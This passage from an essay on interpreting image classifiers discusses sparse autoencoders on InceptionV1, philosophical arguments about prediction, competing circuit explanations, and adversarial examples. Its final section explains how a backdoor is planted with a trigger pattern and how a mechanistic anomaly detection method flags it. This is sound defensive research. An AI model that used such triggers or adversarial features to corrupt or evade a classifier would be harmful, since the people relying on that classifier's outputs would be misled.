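Each d is a fixed pattern across the units, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current picture, and b is a constant. There can be several times as many patterns as units, but training discourages the autoencoder from using more than a few at once. In the four-unit example, it should learn six patterns and describe the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) as "dog" rather than as a mixture of units 1 and 2. The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) would remain ambiguous, because three pairs of features produce them.

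In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. None of the ten curve units responded strongly to curves at certain orientations. The autoencoder found additional curve features that covered several of these orientations. The network had represented those curves, but in combinations of units that nobody could recognise by studying each unit separately.

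The autoencoder also split some polysemantic units. One unit in mixed3b responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. In these, the combined feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

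Gorton calls the paper a very early report based on examples. Some layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton trained each autoencoder on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay within one. That assumption soon proved wrong, when tests on all the branches of mixed3b together showed that many features were spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch known for curve detectors had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

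*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this line of work and reports examples of superposition across layers. It concludes that understanding the network at a larger scale will take more work, and suggests automating the interpretation of features.

Both studies mapped features rather than looking for shortcuts. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used a similar method to find the attention heads in CLIP that pass on written words, but researchers had already known about that shortcut for five years. None of this work shows whether a sparse autoencoder would have revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs to someone who was not looking for it.

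Studying units can reveal unexpected cues. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a group of units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They now think these units help find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps were especially poor at revealing a blurred background as a cue. Blur often shows where an object ends, but it would be missing from photographs in which everything is in focus.

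## Whether mechanisms predict new cases better than behaviour does

Knowing how a classifier works inside should help people predict what it will do with new pictures, and sometimes it has. After examining a network's units, Mu and Andreas correctly guessed that pasting an igloo into a picture would change the network's label from "corridor" to "clean room". But researchers confirmed most of the other shortcuts by editing pictures or testing on new ones, without tracing any computation. Philosophers have long argued about whether good predictions require knowledge of a system's inner workings. They mostly had brains and ordinary computers in mind, but their arguments apply to image classifiers with a few changes.

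### Predicting without the details

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, so a person can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, one assumes it will do what a rational agent would do. A chess computer's opponent cannot calculate its electrical states, but can predict its moves fairly well by assuming it will look for good ones.

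In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett asked what makes such a description more than a convenient fiction. He answered that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 pictures, and the rule "it answers 'horse' when there is a horse" is right about 9,700 of them. Listing the rule and the 300 exceptions takes much less space than listing every answer, so the rule captures a real pattern even though it is sometimes wrong.

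One of Dennett's illustrations was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The glider, an arrangement of five cells, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps, one can apply the rule to every cell 400 times, which takes 16 million calculations on a grid of 200 by 200. One can also divide 400 by 4 and conclude that it will have moved 100 cells along the diagonal. This quicker method fails if the glider runs into something, and then one has to apply the rule to each cell.

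"Gliders move diagonally" is true only under certain conditions, just as "it recognises horses" is. Someone who can see the whole Game of Life grid can see what a glider is about to hit, but nobody can see in advance all the pictures a classifier will be given.

David Marr made a related case in *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which representation and procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, might do so by adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, and might be built from cogs or transistors. Marr thought that we could not explain vision by studying only neurons, just as we could not explain flight by studying only feathers.

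Marr's top level works well for a cash register because we already know somebody built it to add. Suppose an unfamiliar machine has given the right answer to a thousand small sums. If it has only three digit wheels, it will show 000 for 999 + 1. We could discover this by trying large sums, or by opening the case and counting the wheels. Counting the wheels takes far less work than tracing every cog, but it shows exactly where the machine stops adding correctly.

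A complete trace would be much less useful. InceptionV1 performs more than a billion multiplications to label one picture, and a list of them would give the label for only that picture. Millière and Buckner argue that even a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one enormous function, would not explain its behaviour in specific contexts. They also warn against the "Re-description Fallacy", trying to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it only multiplies matrices. Someone who says that an image network can't recognise a horse because it only adds up pixels makes the same mistake.

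Dennett's standard is a sensible way to decide whether a description is worth having, but not whether it will hold outside the data. A rule about horses and a rule about tags could shorten the record of the same 10,000 answers equally well. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors. Someone who has to rely on the classifier for new cases needs to know which pattern will continue.

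### The case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that tests alone often cannot rule out unexpected failures, because there are too many possible inputs. For example, the number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 shades of each colour, has more than 360,000 digits. They think researchers should study a trained network much as biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts and how they fit together. This knowledge would let people anticipate how the network will respond to new inputs.

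Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, which can label an apple as an iPod if somebody sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. They say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this mistake, and that finding units sensitive to both images and text made it easy to explain and predict. They are probably right about ordinary tests, but they overstate how much the units helped. The shortcut explanation was enough to predict the mistake, and the units mainly helped researchers find less obvious text that fools CLIP.

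Knowledge of a network's architecture better supports the claim that mechanisms predict new cases better than behaviour does. A network that starts with a Laplacian cannot respond to a uniform shift in pixel values, and BagNet cannot use the arrangement of its patches. No number of tests could establish such general claims, yet they require no study of the learned weights. However, they only rule out explanations. Finding out which of the remaining cues a network uses requires examining what it learned, either by testing it or by studying its internals.

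Millière and Buckner point out that tests designed for people rely on assumptions about people. If a child names twenty photographed horses correctly, we expect the child to recognise the next one on a beach, because we know a fair amount about how children see. That knowledge doesn't support the same prediction for a network with the same score. Extrapolating from a score therefore relies on a belief about the mechanism, stated or not. This argument is strong, but the belief can be as coarse as "the network responds to the animal", and an experimenter can often test that by changing the scenery.

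A model's failures can mislead us about its abilities, just as its successes can. People make mistakes when they are tired or distracted without lacking the underlying ability, and something similar might be true of a model. For example, networks trained on Waterbirds misclassified many ducks in forests, but a new last layer could recover the right answer from the features the networks had already computed.

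Rabiza argues that mechanistic explanations support general claims about what would happen if things were different. A researcher who knows what a unit contributes can predict the effect of removing it or of changing the input that activates it. Shortcut explanations also support some predictions of this kind. Someone who knows about the copyright tag can predict what would happen if it were missing, and can check by removing it from the picture. The mechanistic explanation has a clear advantage when the change is inside the network, or when nobody has thought of the relevant change to the picture.

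Kästner and Crook accept that this research is expensive and may be worthwhile only where mistakes are serious. But they argue that studying one network may help researchers understand another, since networks with similar designs and tasks may end up with similar parts. That would help a great deal if it held for shortcuts, but the evidence from Mu and Andreas is mixed. Changing the colour of water made several networks misclassify images, while the igloo worked only on the network they had inspected.

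### How far the two are really opposed

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers must describe the behaviour before they can look for what produces it. If they describe it as "recognising horses" when the network responds to a tag, they will look for the wrong parts.

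Behaviour also helps researchers choose between possible mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend experiments that map unusual cases, look for patterns in the failures, and test for "signatures" of particular procedures. For example, a classifier that adds up separate patches should give about the same answer when the patches are rearranged, while one that depends on their arrangement should not. Experiments inside a network also usually rely on behaviour, because researchers switch off a unit and observe how the output changes, as Hufe and colleagues did when they chose which attention heads to disable in CLIP.

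Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that every network has one correct division into parts. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into more or fewer features depending on the settings, and researchers often treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues compare these different divisions to those in biology, where one scientist can study organs and another cells without either being wrong. They say researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

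This is surprisingly close to Dennett's position. Both would keep a description because it works, and neither treats the lowest level as automatically the most real. The remaining dispute is mostly about a practical question, whether it is quicker and safer to run more tests or to look inside for a given classifier and a given kind of new picture. Williams and colleagues don't claim to answer that.

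### One network with thousands of explanations

It is harder to use a network's inner workings to decide which of several behavioural descriptions is right if several accounts of those workings also fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could search nearly all the possibilities.

The first example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several methods give this result. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 if either is true.

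| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are identical, so behaviour on these four inputs cannot distinguish the two procedures. One would hope that looking at the units could.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps that matched the activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

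They also tried the opposite strategy, starting with a procedure and searching for units that might carry it out. To test a match, they changed a step in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. With only two candidate procedures, they found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each procedure.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. An image classifier is far larger but also has far more to do, and nobody knows whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

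Méloux and colleagues studied one image network, which they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. In its small final layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that worked. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large modern models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should explain why.

The 85 circuits may not all conflict with one another. A circuit that still works after the researchers remove everything else is sufficient for the task, but the complete network may not depend on it. A network might contain two separate circuits that each compute XOR, in which case two of the 85 would both correctly describe part of the network. Some of the others may differ only by a minor connection. Neither possibility resolves the conflict between different interpretations of a single circuit.

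If competing explanations agree about every picture someone might use, it matters little for prediction which one is true, a pragmatic reply that Méloux and colleagues mention themselves. The risk is that two accounts of the internals fit all the tested pictures but disagree about a new one. Examining the internals does not remove that risk, but it allows more kinds of test, because researchers can change the units as well as the pixels. Each extra kind of test gives researchers another chance to detect a wrong account.

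### What a change inside the network establishes

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use examples from neuroscience to explain why tests that disable part of a system are hard to interpret. When experimenters briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits too, so the test exaggerates the region's role in singing. The opposite error can occur in neural networks. When researchers disable some attention heads, later parts of the network partly compensate, which makes the heads look less important than they were.

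An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what operation the part is supposed to perform and predicting which other quantities should and should not change. They similarly distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses, a distinction that came up earlier in the discussion of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds.

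Studies also report that some levels of description are more stable than others. In some language models, the overall procedure stayed much the same across training and model size while the parts that carried it out changed. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that span similar sets of directions. In such cases, a more abstract description should carry over better to the next version of a network than a list of its units. This is a point in favour of Marr, although researchers had to experiment on the parts to discover it.

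### Pictures that look mislabelled

All of these arguments assume that people could recognise the cue once they found it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also use cues that people cannot see. They proposed that adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, exploit real regularities in the data. The usual view had been that they exploit meaningless flaws in the network.

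Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature f be any number computed from the picture x. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y·f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0.

In an invented example, photographs of dogs contain faint stripes with a strength of 1 level out of 255, and photographs of cats contain the reverse pattern. If y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and f(x) is the signed strength of the stripes, then y·f(x) is 1 for both animals. A network could detect the stripes by averaging over many pixels, as it could with a small difference in brightness. But an attacker who may change each pixel by 2 levels can turn this +1 into −1 without anyone who looks at the picture noticing, so the feature is useful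 but not robust.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog.
2. Choose another category, such as "cat".
3. Alter the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network answers "cat".
4. Label the altered picture "cat" and add it to the new training set.

To a person, the result looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. The researchers chose the new labels at random in one version, and in the other they gave every image from a category the same new label, so every dog was labelled "cat", for instance. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

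| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The most striking result is in the last row, where the visible animal in each training image perfectly predicted the wrong label. A network that relied on the animal would have failed on every normal photograph. The network got 43.7% right, so the invisible changes carried a lot of information that also holds for ordinary pictures. With random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features, as Gabriel Goh found in a follow-up, but that objection does not apply to the fixed labels, where relying on visible features would give the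 wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also did roughly the reverse. They took a network trained to resist small changes to its input and generated pictures that kept only the features it relied on. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier that was fairly accurate and much harder to fool, so the vulnerability came at least partly from the data.

These results show a limit of the behavioural explanation "it recognises dogs". The explanation may hold for nearly every photograph of a dog that anyone takes, but for each of those photographs there is another that looks the same to a person and for which it fails. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on such features. That is a little too strong, because an explanation can be meaningful and true of ordinary photographs, as long as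 nobody extends it to pictures altered to fool the network.

### Whether an invisible cue is a mistake

The experiment does not show whether the invisible features are shortcuts, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. The features might reflect something about dogs, such as the fine texture of fur, or they might come from how people selected, shrank or compressed the pictures. The blue bands in the photographs of aeroplanes came from this kind of processing, because padding added them.

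Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these features could be artefacts, meaning regular by-products of how a system processes its data. An artefact can be informative without being a property of the object. Lens flare, for example, isn't part of the scene, and people unfamiliar with lenses may mistake it for a light in the sky, but someone who knows how lenses work can use it to tell where the sun was.

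On this view, people should not dismiss a cue just because they can't see it, or trust it just because it predicts well. They need to know how it arises. Mechanistic knowledge is useful here because someone who knows where an artefact comes from can predict when it will disappear, for instance when a different camera takes the photograph. But the relevant mechanism may lie in the camera or the image software rather than the classifier. A test on pictures from another source could also show whether the cue still predicts well, without explaining it.

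A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions whether the invisible features, which resemble noise, can be as useful as visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues had used features taken from networks trained with labels. The paper argues that if these features were as good as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that they are not real features.

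Other adversarial examples may simply exploit faults in a network. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and found that new networks could learn nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful features invisible to people are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for the examples that don't rely on such features and instead exploit flaws in one set of weights.

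Testing whether a change also fools other networks can therefore help show where a cue comes from. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on their relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures. A cue that many separately trained networks share probably comes from the data, while one that affects a single network probably does not. For invisible cues, comparing networks may reveal more than a long study of one network's units.

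### Asking whether one answer arose in the usual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid much of this difficulty. It tests whether a classifier reached a particular answer in the same way as it reaches its normal answers, which is easier than explaining how the classifier works. In principle, it could flag a correct label that the classifier reached for an unusual reason, which an accuracy score cannot do.

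In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a method of this kind mainly on backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some training pictures and labels them all "aeroplane". A network trained on these pictures classifies normal pictures correctly but outputs "aeroplane" whenever it detects the trigger. Backdoors are convenient for research because researchers know which outputs are abnormal.

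The method needs the trained network and a small set of trusted pictures that it is known to process normally. It makes many copies of the network with slightly different weights, and records the loss, a measure of error, for each picture in each copy. New pictures have no labels, so the loss is measured against the network's own original answer. If two pictures rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with four copies:

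| Copy of the network | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Picture with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The trusted aeroplane's losses have a correlation of 1 with the new aeroplane's and 0 with the triggered picture's. One version of the method averages the correlations within each category of trusted pictures and takes the highest average. A low result suggests that the network processes the tested picture differently from every trusted one.

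Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven existing defences on four collections of small images. Their score combines the fall in the attack's success rate with the fall in normal accuracy:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94.

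| Share of training pictures with the trigger | Best earlier defence | New method, one picture at a time | New method, all pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The improvement at 5% is large, but no method does well at 0.1%, given that a score of 0.5 means no protection. The results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers chose the cut-off between normal and abnormal that gave the best score, and a real user would have to choose it without knowing which pictures carried a trigger. The best way of combining the correlations varied between datasets. A plain average was the best of the one-at-a-time versions on traffic signs (0.98) but the worst on Tiny-ImageNet (0.78).

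The method takes more computation than checking a network's activations, since it has to run many altered copies. It doesn't identify the unusual mechanism. Keenan and colleagues present it as a way to find cases that deserve closer study. In a preliminary test, adversarial examples and pictures from an unrelated collection also formed separate groups. That is encouraging, but a network can classify an unfamiliar picture correctly, so a detector that flags everything new may raise many false alarms.

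Natural shortcuts are probably harder to detect than backdoors. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a backdoor must depend mainly on weights that hardly affect the classification of normal pictures, because otherwise it would reduce normal accuracy and somebody would notice. The copyright tag, by contrast, helped the classifier with ordinary horse photographs, so the weights that responded to it also mattered for normal accuracy. Anders and colleagues' activation-based method had similarly caught deliberate sabotage but missed a patch on real aeroplanes.

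The trusted set causes a related problem, since people must trust how the network processes those pictures as well as its answers. If the set included tagged horse photographs from PASCAL VOC, using the tag would count as normal. A set without tagged pictures might make the next tagged one stand out, but someone would build such a set only if they already suspected the tag or happened to collect the horses from another archive.
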